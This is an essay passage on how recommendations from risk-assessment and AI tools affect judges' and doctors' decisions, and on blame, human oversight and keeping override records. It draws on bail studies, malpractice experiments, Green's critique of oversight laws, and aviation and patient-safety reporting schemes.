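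In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The risk scoring did not change. A judge could still require money bail by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change among high-risk defendants. The starting rate was 31%, so this was an increase of about half. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

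Albright also compared cases on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges reacted to the word "high". The remaining 6.2 points are an estimate of the recommendation's effect, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate just above the cutoff.

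The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

Her explanation is that judges compare two risks to their own reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge rates the harm from the resulting criticism at 4. The expected harm from leniency is 0.8. If money bail has a 60% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge rates the harm from that at 1, the expected harm is 0.6, so the judge requires money bail. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame. If that reduces the harm from criticism from 4 to 2.5, the expected harm from leniency falls to 0.5, and the judge releases the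 defendant without money bail, even though the predicted chance of misconduct is still 20%.

The results fit this account, but the study did not measure blame. Judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Albright cites theoretical work by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations change what decision-makers prefer. Adherence rose even though the tool's predictions had not improved, so an evaluator should not treat the increase as evidence of greater accuracy.

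The same reasoning implies that departing from advice can increase blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A judge who jails someone against a recommendation to release risks less blame, because nobody can observe whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. Officials therefore often have the most reason to hide lenient overrides, whose outcomes would be the most useful for evaluating the tool.

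### How jurors judge doctors who depart from AI advice

Doctors face a similar problem in malpractice cases. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The doctor had either followed or rejected an AI system's recommendation of standard or unusual care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

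A doctor who rejected advice to give standard care was departing from both the AI and normal practice, so the first result can't be attributed to the AI alone. A later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the doctor's mistake the same. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if there had been no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms tended to make them judge the radiologist less harshly.

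That last finding suggests complete records could protect doctors. A doctor who dismissed an alarm has a better defence if the hospital can show that most such alarms were false. But the hospital can do this only if it has kept records of the alarms, including those other doctors dismissed. Doctors who hide their overrides to protect themselves may therefore weaken the defence of a colleague who is sued later.

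These experiments used short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation. They also don't show that fear of a lawsuit makes doctors leave overrides unrecorded. The evidence that legal concerns shape records is more direct in policing, where Axon, for example, decided not to store AI drafts.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He cites research in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice and gave too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised. Giving the final decision to people who can't reliably correct a system, he argues, offers false reassurance and lets officials approve tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

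The rules also give officials someone to blame. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police for how they used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

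Green finds another problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to provide it. Nobody could check what the judge would have done without the score, either. If the judge had recorded a sentence before seeing it, the court would have had some evidence.

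One reply is that some oversight can be useful even when average performance is bad. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm. Green acknowledges that workers at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline overrode many mistaken scores, and that better training and design could help. He suggests that asking for a preliminary decision may improve results, though this did not help in the later heart-sound trial.

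Another reply is that a flawed overseer may still be better than none. In Dane County, following the tool alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. But Green does not propose leaving decisions to machines. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. In his view, an agency should not adopt a system that people can't make safe enough.

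His evidence about judges is also less conclusive than it appears. He counts overrides that led to more detention as harmful, which is reasonable if one thinks too many people are in jail. But the detention rate can't show which of those defendants would have committed crimes if released.

Green's proposal would require good override records, because an agency can't show that its staff correct a system's mistakes without knowing what the system recommended. The records must also include the choices of managers and suppliers. If a log identified the officer who accepted a match, but not the chief who bought the system or the person who set its threshold, it would be easier to blame the officer alone.

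### Protected reporting and the right to see the record

One way to encourage honesty is to protect people who report their own mistakes, as American aviation does. A pilot can report a mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. If the pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive any penalty, provided the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. Investigators then learn about dangerous situations that pilots might otherwise keep to themselves.

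A hospital could promise not to discipline doctors who explain their overrides. But voluntary reports can't replace a log, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. If doctors submit 50 reports of bad AI advice, the system may have given bad advice 50 times or 5,000. The reports can show why doctors override the system, but not how often they override it or how accurate the system is.

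Confidentiality also disadvantages the people affected. A patient harmed after a doctor dismissed a correct warning has a strong claim to know about it, as does a defendant jailed against a recommendation to release. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. An organisation that didn't record whether its staff followed the system's advice would struggle to give an accurate explanation.

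American patient safety law offers a possible compromise. Since 2005 it has protected certain reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, but patients and courts can still obtain the original medical record. AI decision logs could be divided the same way. The person affected could see the recommendation, the decision, the reason given at the time and the outcome, while a doctor's later account to a safety team would be confidential.

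Doctors might still write guarded reasons if patients could read them. But software can store the recommendation and the final order without relying on anyone to be candid, and evaluators need those entries most. Confidentiality is easier to justify for a doctor's later account, which the doctor might otherwise never give.
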